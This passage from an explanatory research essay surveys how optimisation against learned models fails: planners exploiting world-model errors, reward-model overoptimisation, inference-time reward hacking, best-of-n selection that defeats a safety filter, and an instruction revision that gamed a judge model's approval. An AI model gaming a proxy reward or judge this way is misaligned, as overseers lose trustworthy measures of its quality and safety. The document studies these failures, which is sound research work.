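| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 0.67 | 0.52 | 6% |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0% |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0% |

The check raised success in all seven combinations with heavy losses. It lowered success in five of the other six, and Tian and colleagues recommend leaving those planners unchanged. Even with the check, minimising the cost function for too long can still reduce success. When they doubled the search on Wall to 60 iterations, success with the check fell to 0.65, still far above the 0.28 for CEM alone.

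Replanning removes most of the check's benefit on Wall, where CEM succeeds 88 per cent of the time without the check and 89 per cent with it. The standard procedure on Wall stops each search after ten iterations, before the plans get worse, and gives the agent a second attempt. On Cube, the check still raises success under replanning from 70 to 81 per cent.

The idea of penalising such mismatches came from *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), which compares individual actions instead of sums. The paper reports consistent improvements across four world models and six tasks, including handling soft objects, and the same accuracy as ordinary planning with much less computing. When Tian and colleagues compared individual actions on their own models, success on Wall without replanning was 0.64, better than CEM alone but worse than with sums. With replanning it was 0.76, worse than CEM alone. On TwoRoom,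 a network could recover the sums almost perfectly from pairs of states, but its predictions of individual actions were no better than always guessing the average action. The two methods have the same target when the world model predicts a state after every action.

Several groups apply related checks while training the world model. *FICReg* uses a fixed network of the same kind as g to check the model's predictions, and *World Action Verifier* (2026) compares forward and backward predictions to find errors for the model to learn from. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the model to compare the action taken with alternatives, and reports substantially smaller errors when robots carry out the resulting plans.

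### Gradient-based planning

Gradients make planning much faster. On PushT, gradient-based planning takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes on one processor, while CEM takes between a few minutes and more than half an hour. But the results have usually been worse. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, investigated why by measuring

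gap = true cost − predicted cost

on 50 problems in PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a target in a maze. With gradient-based planning, the predicted cost fell but the true cost did not, so the gap grew. With CEM there was practically no gap.

The researchers considered two explanations. The search might reach states unlike any in the training data, or the predicted cost might vary so irregularly with the actions that gradient descent gets stuck on poor plans. They designed a fix for each. Online world modelling runs the gradient-based planner, carries out its plans in a simulator, and trains the world model on the results. Adversarial world modelling needs no simulator. It takes recorded transitions, finds small changes to the state and action that would most increase the prediction error, and trains the model to predict the recorded next state from the changed inputs. It computes these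 changes in a single step that shifts all the inputs together, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with images.

All results in the table use replanning. The first four rows are success rates in per cent, and the last two are scores out of 100 for how closely a rope or a pile of particles matched the goal.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online | Gradient, adversarial | CEM, original model |
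|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Rope | 18 | – | 39 | 39 |
| Granular | 74 | – | 79 | 80 |

Adversarial training improved gradient-based planning on every task and brought it roughly level with CEM. The smaller differences from CEM could easily be due to chance, since each task had 50 problems and the standard deviations were up to 12 points.

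Online world modelling helped only on PointMaze. It did not reduce the gap between predicted and true cost, and in plots from PushT it left the predicted cost surface about as irregular as before, whereas adversarial training made it smoother. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not make gradient-based planning work. This seems too strong, since they trained for only one pass over 500 to 6,000 corrected plans per task. But it is what one would expect if each round of training fixes some errors and leaves many others for gradient descent to find, as happened with the digit classifier that Nguyen and colleagues retrained on its own fooling images.

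Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, found a stark example of such errors. Their planner, GRASP, adjusts the intermediate states as well as the actions, with a penalty when consecutive states don't fit the world model's predictions. This lets the computer work on all the steps in parallel, but it also gives the search thousands of extra variables it can adjust to exploit the model's errors. Even from states far from the goal, a tiny change to the state made the model predict that the agent would reach the goal in one step while doing nothing.

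GRASP avoids this by ignoring the gradient with respect to the states that go into the world model, but it still uses the gradient with respect to the actions. It also adds noise to the states so that the search doesn't settle too early. On PushT with 40 steps to plan, cutting off the state gradient raised success from 46.6 to 59.0 per cent. CEM did slightly better at that length, with 61.4 per cent, but GRASP did better on longer plans, with 43.4 per cent against CEM's 30.2 at 50 steps and 10.4 against 2.8 at 80 steps. However, Psenka and colleagues state that all these figures measure success under the learned world model. A plan that exploited the model's errors would count as a success, so the figures show that GRASP is a better optimiser for the longer plans, but not that its plans work.

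### Is CEM safer than gradient descent?

Agrawal and colleagues describe CEM as apparently more robust to model error, whereas Tian and colleagues found that it lost half the problems it had solved on Wall, but their measurements agree. Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues found that CEM with the same world model lost none of the 50 problems it had solved. For Wall, Agrawal and colleagues report only success with replanning, which was 82 per cent for CEM, close to the 88 per cent that Tian and colleagues obtained with replanning. Agrawal and colleagues also used the released Wall data, so the wrong position labels may have affected their Wall results too.

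CEM seems safer than gradient descent when a model's errors are narrow, probably because it is unlikely to sample them and it averages its best 30 sequences. Gradient descent can follow the slope of the cost function into an error that sampling would miss. On Wall, the model underestimated the effect of every large action, an error wide enough that random sampling could find it and averaging would not remove it. Whether CEM is safe therefore depends on the model and the task, and good results with replanning don't show that it is safe for a robot that has to commit to a whole plan.

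### Keeping plans close to past experience

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as an adversarial attack on an agent's own model in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. They trained a world model on about half a million steps of data from a simulated chemical reactor, then used 10,000 gradient steps to plan how to open and close the reactor's three valves. The plan changed the valves abruptly, and in the simulator the reactor exceeded its pressure limit, which the model had not predicted.

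Their remedy was to penalise unfamiliar plans. A denoising autoencoder is a network that learns to remove random noise from examples. Boney and colleagues trained one on short stretches of past states and actions. For small amounts of noise, the best possible denoiser is

g(x) = x + σ² ∇ log p(x)

where σ is the size of the noise and p(x) is how probable x is in past experience. The correction g(x) − x points towards more familiar behaviour and is usually large when x is unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of ‖g(x) − x‖² from the plan's score. With this penalty, the reactor reached its new production rate faster than under a controller that engineers had designed. (Diffusion planners take the idea further by generating whole plans that resemble recorded ones.)

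The penalty also helped in a simulated running task called Half-cheetah. Without it, gradient-based planning failed completely because the chosen actions made the simulation unstable. With it, gradient-based planning had an average return of 12,796 and CEM had 12,967, compared with 10,955 for CEM without the penalty. These averages come from only three models and vary a good deal between runs, so the small difference between the two methods with the penalty means little. In balancing a pole on a cart, a simple task with one control, planning stayed within the training data anyway and the penalty made no noticeable difference.

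In one PushT example from *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026), CEM achieved a lower predicted cost than an expert's own actions, 4.40 compared with 4.75, by using actions up to 2.32 times as large as the expert's largest. To guard against this, the paper's planner, LEAP, starts with actions suggested by a network trained on demonstrations and improves them with gradients. A second network translates the predicted states into physical quantities such as positions, and LEAP penalises plans for which these don't match the goal. Finally, it forces the actions into the permitted range. LEAP's average success rate over four tasks was 94.8 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for CEM.

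That comparison doesn't show how much each precaution contributes to the gain, and starting near an expert's actions may account for much of it. The translation into physical quantities is also limited because it relies on the world model's own prediction. If the model predicts a realistic arrival at the goal for a plan that will fail, the second network will output positions that match the goal, which won't reveal the error.

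Staying close to past experience can limit a robot's progress while it is still learning. Boney and colleagues' agent learned to run within a few attempts, faster than its main competitor, a planner that used CEM with an ensemble of world models and no penalty. But it stopped improving after about ten attempts, and the competitor eventually overtook it. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the penalty, which discourages the agent from trying the unfamiliar actions that would show where its model is wrong.

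## What happens when a language model's outputs are chosen by search?

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or a piece of a word. Ordinary sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A search instead compares several texts, so it needs a way to score them. The score can be the language model's own probability for the text or a rating from a separate reward model. Using the language model's own probability requires no second model, but the search can still fail badly.

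### The most probable text is not a typical text

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result of every flip. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has probability 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, so it is about 11 million times less likely. But about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, and their combined probability is about 8 per cent. The number of heads will be between 50 and 70 about 97 per cent of the time, and in practice it will never be 100.

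Sampling 100 flips from a perfect model of a coin biased towards heads gives sequences like the ones the coin produces. Searching the same model for its most probable sequence always gives 100 heads, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right. Ordinary writing is more like the sampled sequences, because it contains a fair number of words that were not the most likely choice at that point.

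*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that, in open-ended writing, searching for the most probable continuation produced repetitive and overly generic text. In one example the search got stuck in a loop. The coin example explains why such text is too predictable, but a loop is probably also a model error, since people rarely repeat themselves without end. Plain sampling occasionally drew very improbable tokens, and one sampled passage was hard to follow and included an invented species of bird, the "umidauda". The paper's remedy, nucleus sampling, draws at random from the smallest set of tokens that together have most of the probability.

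### Empty translations

In translation, the most probable output can be nothing at all. A translation model computes the probability of a translation y of a sentence x by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_J | y₁, …, y_{J−1}, x)

The last token is a marker that ends the translation. Each token multiplies the translation's probability by a factor below 1, so adding a token always lowers it. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this to find the most probable translation with certainty. They started from the translation found by an ordinary search, then built up the alternatives token by token, dropping each one as soon as its probability fell below that of the best translation so far.

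They used exact search to find a model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8 per cent of the sentences, that translation was empty. The table compares exact search with two approximate methods. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step, and beam search keeps several partial translations (ten here). BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

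| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of ten | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

To see how this can happen, suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to ending the translation at once, and 0.6 to each of the 20 tokens in a good translation. The good translation has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, so the empty one is 27 times as probable. Here, unlike with the coin, the model has made a mistake, because a competent translator would hardly ever leave a sentence blank. The mistake is small enough that sampling would leave only one sentence in a thousand blank, but exact search would leave all of them blank.

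As this arithmetic suggests, the problem was worst for long sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne also tested three other models and found that between 25.8 and 47.7 per cent of the most probable translations were empty. The strongest model had the lowest rate. These systems all date from 2018 or 2019, so we can't assume the same rates for current chatbots.

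The problem arises mainly when search compares texts of different lengths. On about half the sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne required exact search to produce a translation as long as the one from beam search. It then scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search, compared with 27.2 when it could choose any length. A common correction divides the log probability by the length. With that correction, exact search scored 36.4, slightly below uncorrected beam search.

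### Why a narrow beam works

Beam search extends each of its k partial texts by every possible token and keeps the k most probable results. In the example above, a beam of ten discards the empty translation at the first step if at least ten opening words have a probability above 1 in 1,000. A much wider beam may keep it. If it does, the other candidates lose probability with every token they add, until the empty translation is the most probable. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, shows that the BLEU score of one English–German system peaks at a beam size of 10 and falls with wider beams as the translations become too short.

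Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, worked out which objective a narrow beam maximises. They used the surprisal of each token, the negative logarithm of its probability:

u_t(y_t) = −log P(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x)

They proved that greedy search finds the exact maximum of

log P(y | x) − λ Σ_t ( u_t(y_t) − min u_t )²

as λ becomes very large, where min u_t is the surprisal of the most probable token at step t. A similar penalty on sets of texts gives beam search. Because the penalty squares each difference, one very surprising token costs more than several mildly surprising ones. In the example, ending at once has a surprisal of 6.9 nats, compared with 0.5 for each word of the good translation.

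Meister and colleagues connect this to the cognitive science hypothesis that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In their translation experiments, text with more even surprisal had higher BLEU scores. Exact search also performed about as well as beam search once they added penalties for uneven surprisal to its objective. Thorough search therefore made translations worse only because probability alone was a poor measure of translation quality.

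### Optimising against a learned reward

Developers usually want more from a chatbot than probable text, so they train a reward model on human judgements and select answers that it scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the limits of such selection. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised answers against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

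The gold score first rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fitted the results well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gain in gold score was

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

The coefficient α reflects how much the search gains at first, and β how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. Both depend on the proxy and the search method. The second formula can't hold for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

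The formula given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-n comes from the winner's place in the ranking. Let u be an answer's percentile in the proxy's ranking, from 0 to 1. All n samples fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has the density n uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single sample. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

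since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n. With n = 1,000 this gives 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.909 nats, so d is about 2.43. With n = 60,000, d is about 3.16. Taking 60 times as many samples therefore increases d by only 30 per cent. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at n = 1,000, for instance, the gain would not disappear until n reached about 50 billion. Past the peak, increasing n therefore degrades a language model's answers slowly. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger divergences because each training step starts from the model altered by the previous one.

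Larger proxies could withstand more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same for all proxy sizes while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. When the language model writing the answers had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, its answers started out better and gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

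How the study's two search methods compare depends on the measure. Reinforcement learning gained less per nat of KL divergence than best-of-n, as OpenAI had found before. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. A KL divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too large or needlessly small for another.

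The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts the effect of periodically training a new proxy on fresh judgements. If developers use k proxies in succession, each for an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score should be β d ln k higher than with a single proxy. This assumes that α and β stay the same for every proxy and that the distances add up, which the researchers did not test.

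A gold reward model is still a learned model, and one of the study's examples shows that it can be wrong. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy model's top choice among ten answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34. Its top choice among 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The study's smooth curves are averages over many questions. They show how well a small model's ratings approximate a larger model's, and the larger model's ratings are not quite the same as true quality.

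Over-optimisation also occurs with direct alignment algorithms, which adjust a language model on preference data without first training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured their results by how often GPT-4, OpenAI's chatbot model, rated an answer above the one in the dataset. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not stop the over-optimisation.

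### How many samples are too many?

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied the point where selection begins to do harm. They call it the hacking threshold, meaning the setting beyond which true quality falls while the proxy score and the KL divergence continue to rise. For best-of-n, the setting is the number of samples. If r(u) is the average quality of answers at percentile u of the proxy's ranking, the average quality of the winner is

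f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

In their illustration, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. Quality rises with the score up to about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. A single sample has an average quality of 0.19. The average is 0.68 for the highest-scoring of 12 or 13 samples, 0.27 for the highest-scoring of 100, and 0.03 for the highest-scoring of 1,000.

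Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possible curves, according to how quality changes with the score at the two ends of the ranking:

| As n grows, true quality … | Near the bottom of the ranking, quality … | Near the top, quality … |
|---|---|---|
| keeps improving | rises with the score | rises with the score |
| improves, then declines ("reward hacking") | rises | falls |
| declines, then improves ("reward grokking") | falls | rises |
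| declines from the start | falls | falls |

Their theorem, that f(n) changes direction at most once for any bounded r(u), is too general. For example, suppose an answer has a quality of 1 if it is between the 40th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01 per cent, and 0 otherwise. Average quality then rises from 0.50 for one sample to 0.67 for the best of three, falls to about 0.01 for the best of 100, and rises again to 0.63 for the best of 10,000. The theorem does hold if r(u) itself changes direction at most once, as it does in their illustration.

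The conditions in the table can also give the wrong prediction, because n can't be less than 1. If quality is u(1 − u), so that the best answers are in the middle of the ranking, the best of two is no better on average than a single sample, and the best of three is worse. The table predicts an improvement followed by a decline.

A developer who can measure true quality for some answers can estimate the threshold. The paper's procedure, HedgeTune, makes this estimate once and then fixes the strength of selection. Besides best-of-n, it can tune soft best-of-n, which draws n samples and picks one with probability proportional to e^{λ × score}. When λ is zero, the scores have no effect, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n.

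HedgeTune can also tune best-of-Poisson, a method Khalaf and colleagues introduced to reach a given average proxy score with as little KL divergence as possible. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates one more sample than that number, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The ideal method would multiply the probability of every text by e^{λ × score}, but sampling from the result would require adding up the probabilities of all possible texts. Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of this ideal if the scores are uniformly distributed. True quality still falls when μ is too large, just as it does when n is too large in best-of-n.

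The first experiment used 60,000 summaries of one online post and a proxy that matched the true reward exactly except among the highest-scoring summaries, where its ranking was reversed. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more samples.

The second experiment used real errors. Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies on the judgements of a larger reward model and applied them to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, true reward followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. With others, it fell from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all. With a few, it recovered late. The rise and fall was more pronounced when the researchers had reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between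 human judges, and when the proxy had less training data.

### Selecting among answers that pass a safety filter

Many systems sample several answers, discard those that a learned safety filter flags as dangerous, and return the remaining answer with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) found that choosing by reward can undo some of the filter's protection. The filter wrongly accepts a few unsafe answers. If the reward model tends to give some of these very high scores, drawing more samples makes the system more likely to return one of them.

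They illustrate this with a simple simulation. Of all answers, 39 per cent are safe and pass the filter, 1 per cent are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the rest. Safe answers have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1 for unsafe ones. With one sample, 2.3 per cent of accepted answers are unsafe. With 8,192 samples, the accepted answer with the highest reward-model score is unsafe 99.96 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the accepted answers keeps the rate near its starting level, so the filter's mistakes alone don't explain the increase.

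The number of samples this takes depends on how often the model produces unsafe answers that rank at the top. If 1 per cent of all samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 63 per cent of the time with 100 samples and 99 per cent with 500. Wachi and colleagues also proved that this can happen however small the average errors of the filter and reward model are, provided the system draws enough samples.

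The effect was much weaker in real language models. Wachi and colleagues collected 256 answers to each of 714 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, screened the answers, and a separate classifier labelled which of the accepted ones were unsafe. When a reward model called Beaver chose among the accepted answers, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1 per cent with one sample to 13.4 per cent with 256. With another reward model, Skywork, and the same answers, filter and safety labels, the share fell to 6.8 per cent.

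To explain the difference, they separated the prompts where every accepted answer was unsafe from those where an unsafe answer had outscored a safe one. With 256 samples, the first group accounted for 1.6 percentage points under both reward models. The second accounted for 11.7 points with Beaver and 5.3 with Skywork. So whether more samples made the system less safe depended on how the reward model ranked the unsafe answers that the filter had accepted. The classifier that judged safety was also a learned model, so the absolute rates are less certain than this comparison.

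### Selecting one step at a time

Best-of-n compares complete answers, but a search can also choose between partial ones. In mathematics, for example, a step-level reward model rates each line of a solution. The search can sample several versions of the next line, keep the one with the highest rating and continue from there. Beam search keeps several partial solutions instead of one, and tree search can return to an earlier line and try a different continuation.

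Selecting at every step puts much more pressure on the scorer than selecting among complete solutions, for the same amount of generated text. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the search keeps the best of four candidates at each. It generates 40 steps, as much text as four complete solutions. Best-of-4 on complete solutions can make a solution at most four times as likely as before, while selecting at every step can make it up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely. The KL divergence from the original model can reach 10 × (ln 4 − 3/4), or about 6.4 nats. Best-of-n would need about 1,600 complete solutions to match that.

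The extra pressure is useful if the ratings are accurate, because the search can drop a bad line before wasting computation on the rest of it. But if the scorer overrates a certain kind of line, the search can choose that kind repeatedly. Wachi and colleagues' theory covers only independent samples, not beam search or tree search. They suggest that repeatedly steering towards high scores may amplify a filter's mistakes more than best-of-n does, but they have not tested this.

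### When more selection does no harm

An inaccurate scorer does not always lead to a decline. Taking more samples never makes the winner worse on average if the proxy gives better answers higher scores, however distorted its scale. Wahi's case of an equal error for every candidate is the simplest example. (An exact checker, such as a program that verifies a proof, never ranks a wrong answer above a right one.)

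As n grows, the winner's percentile u shifts upwards, so its average quality can't fall as long as r(u), the average quality at percentile u, never decreases with u. This condition is weaker than a correct ranking, because individual answers can still be in the wrong order. The earlier example with independent normal errors meets it, because an answer's expected quality there is half its score.

The proxy score can also improve while quality stays the same. Wahi reports a case from a system in commercial use, where an automated search revised the instructions given to a language model that looked for defects. One revision raised a judging model's approval rate for the explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by making them use vocabulary that the judge tended to approve. The precision of the defect detection did not change. Since the revised instructions apply to every later input, one such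 revision can affect far more answers than a single best-of-n selection.

It is hard to tell in advance whether average quality keeps rising at the top of a proxy's ranking, which is where a thorough search selects its outputs. A random test set of 1,000 answers contains, on average, only one from the top 0.1 per cent, but the sample the proxy ranks highest out of 1,000 comes from that group about 63 per cent of the time.

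## How does generating an output directly avoid the problem?

A generator also makes mistakes, and it can produce pictures as strange as the ones that fool a classifier. Sampling rarely produces them because no step searches for them. If a strange picture has a one-in-a-million chance of being generated, it will appear about once in a million samples, however highly a classifier would rate it.

### Why average accuracy is enough

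Training makes a generator's distribution p_θ resemble the training distribution p. In the simplest version, it lowers the average of −log p_θ(x) over the training examples. Apart from a constant, this is the average of log(p(x)/p_θ(x)), which is a KL divergence. Now let B be any set of bad outputs. The chance that a sample belongs to B is

p_θ(B) ≤ p(B) + d

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and p_θ give to any one set. A standard inequality says that d is at most √(KL/2), with the divergence in nats. A divergence of 0.02 nats can therefore add at most 10 percentage points to the chance of a bad output. The number of outputs in B makes no difference. B could contain nearly every possible picture, which is exactly the situation in which a low average error failed to protect a scorer from search.

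Real image generators probably have much larger divergences, since small errors in many thousands of numbers add up, so the inequality is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. In practice, developers look at samples, which is a fair test because users will get outputs from the same distribution. If 1,000 samples include no bad picture, the developers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of bad pictures is below about 0.3 per cent. They would learn very little from the same test about the pictures that a search might find.

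### Conditioning compared with maximising

People usually want a particular kind of output, or a good one, and a generator can provide it by conditioning. If y is the property they want, Bayes' rule gives

p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x) / p(y)

Here p(x) is how often the generator produces x, and p(y | x) is the probability that x has the property. A different approach is to sample from all possible values of x in proportion to exp(s(x)), where s is a learned score. That formula has no p(x), so nothing in it favours ordinary outputs.

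Suppose a generator produces faces 10 per cent of the time, other ordinary scenes almost 90 per cent of the time, and, once in a trillion samples, static that fools a face classifier. The classifier gives the faces a 0.99 probability of being a face, the other scenes 0.01 and the static 0.9999. When conditioned on "face", the generator produces faces 92 per cent of the time, other scenes 8 per cent of the time, and static about once in 100 billion samples.

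Now suppose s is the classifier's log-odds and we sample from all possible pictures with probability proportional to exp(s). Each fooling picture is about 100 times as likely to be drawn as each face, but the number of fooling pictures matters even more. If there are a trillion times as many of them as faces, the sample will almost certainly be static.

Conditioning on y can make an output at most 1/p(y) times as likely as before, because p(y | x) can't exceed 1. In the example, that limit is about 9. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit of n. If one sample in 1,000 has the requested property, conditioning on it applies at most about 10 bits of optimisation pressure, as much as keeping the best of 1,000 samples. The limit rises as the property becomes rarer, and there is no limit if no output in the training distribution has it.

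Conditioning can still produce the wrong thing, but the wrong thing will usually look realistic. A classifier that can't tell people from shop-window mannequins will accept convincing pictures of mannequins. The share of accepted pictures that are wrong is higher when the request is rare. If one picture in 10,000 shows what someone wants, and the classifier accepts all of those and one in 1,000 of the others, about 91 per cent of the accepted pictures will be wrong. Many generators are trained directly on captioned pictures and so don't need a separate classifier, but they learn any mistakes in the captions.

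### Guidance in diffusion models

At each step, a diffusion model (a generator that works by removing noise) estimates ∇ log p(z | c), the direction that makes the noisy picture z more probable given the request c. Classifier guidance adds a second term. As Ho and Salimans (2022) write it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, each step follows

∇ log p(z | c) + w ∇ log p(c | z)

The first term leads towards pictures that are common in the training data for that request, and the second leads towards pictures that a classifier confidently matches to it. The guidance weight w sets the balance. The results come approximately from a distribution proportional to

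p(z | c) p(c | z)^w

With w = 0, this is ordinary conditional sampling. (Papers differ on where to start counting. In *Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More* (2025), w = 1 means no extra guidance, and settings for the Stable Diffusion image generators follow that convention.)

A large w turns sampling back into search because w is an exponent on the classifier's probability. If the classifier gives one picture a probability of 0.99 and another 0.90, guidance favours the first by a factor of 1.1 at w = 1, but by about 14,000 at w = 100. In the earlier example, the fooling static would overtake the faces once the exponent reached about 2,500. As w grows without limit, only the pictures with the highest classifier confidence remain, and that confidence is what gradient ascent on the pixels maximises.

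Ho and Salimans were concerned that classifier guidance might already be an adversarial attack at ordinary weights. It follows a classifier's gradient, and the usual measures of picture quality also rely on a classifier, so better results might partly come from fooling it. Their alternative, classifier-free guidance, trains one network both with and without the request, by removing the request from a random 10 to 20 per cent of the training examples. Each sampling step then combines the two noise predictions:

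(1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z)

By Bayes' rule, log p(c | z) equals log p(z | c) − log p(z) plus a constant, so the difference between the predictions is used in place of the classifier's gradient. With real networks, this difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier, so Ho and Salimans argue that following it is not an attack on a classifier.

Classifier guidance needs an extra classifier that can handle noisy images, but it can be small and fast. Classifier-free guidance needs no extra model but runs the large network twice per step. It has become the standard method, according to *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025).

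Both methods produce less varied outputs as the weight increases. The table shows Ho and Salimans's results for classifier-free guidance on pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. FID measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The Inception score rises when a classifier labels each picture confidently and the set covers many labels.

| Guidance weight w | FID | Inception score |
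|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

The Inception score kept rising long after FID began to get worse. FID also gets worse when pictures become less varied, so this pattern may not be over-optimisation, even though it looks like it. Ho and Salimans found that strong guidance made individual pictures look better, although their colours were often saturated. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), raising the guidance weight from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 typically made the pictures much less diverse. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) illustrates the trade-off with points on a plane, where guidance removes the outliers but crowds the remaining samples into the centre of the distribution.

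Strong guidance can also magnify the network's own errors. If the two noise predictions had independent errors of equal size, the combined error at w = 4 would be 6.4 times as large as either one. The actual increase is probably smaller, because the same network makes both predictions and their errors partly cancel.

### Asking a policy for a high return

Conditioning also works for actions. The return is the total reward from a sequence of actions. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a model on recorded states, actions and the returns that followed. To use it, someone requests a high return, and the model samples actions that tended to come before such returns. After each step, the program subtracts the reward received from the amount still to be earned. With perfect training, the policy would be

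π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

where s is the state, a the action, R the requested return and β the behaviour that produced the data. The policy never searches for the action with the highest estimated value, so it doesn't seek out overrated actions.

Generating an output directly can, however, reproduce choices that did well only by luck. Suppose a safe action always returns 50, while a gamble returns 100 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. Only the gamble ever led to 100 in the data, so a policy conditioned on a return of 100 will always gamble, and its average return will be 1.

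Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when this approach is reliable. Consider a task with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest chance, at any step, that the outcome differs from a fixed prediction, and let α be the smallest probability, over all starting states, that the recorded behaviour earned the requested return. If the program reduces the target by each reward received, the average return falls short of the request by at most

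ε (1/α + 2) H²

With H = 10, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only 1 per cent of the recorded attempts earned the requested return (α = 0.01), the bound rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing. Return conditioning therefore needs an almost deterministic task and a request that is reasonably common in the data. It also has trouble combining the good beginning of one recorded attempt with the good ending of another if no single attempt had both.

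If the requested return exceeds every return in the data, α is zero and the formula for the policy divides zero by zero. The network still produces an action, but it is extrapolating from an unfamiliar input, even though nobody searched for that input. Chen and colleagues found that Decision Transformer could sometimes beat the best recorded score in the video game Seaquest when given a higher target. But *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tung Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) showed that performance can fall sharply when the requested return is higher than any in the data.

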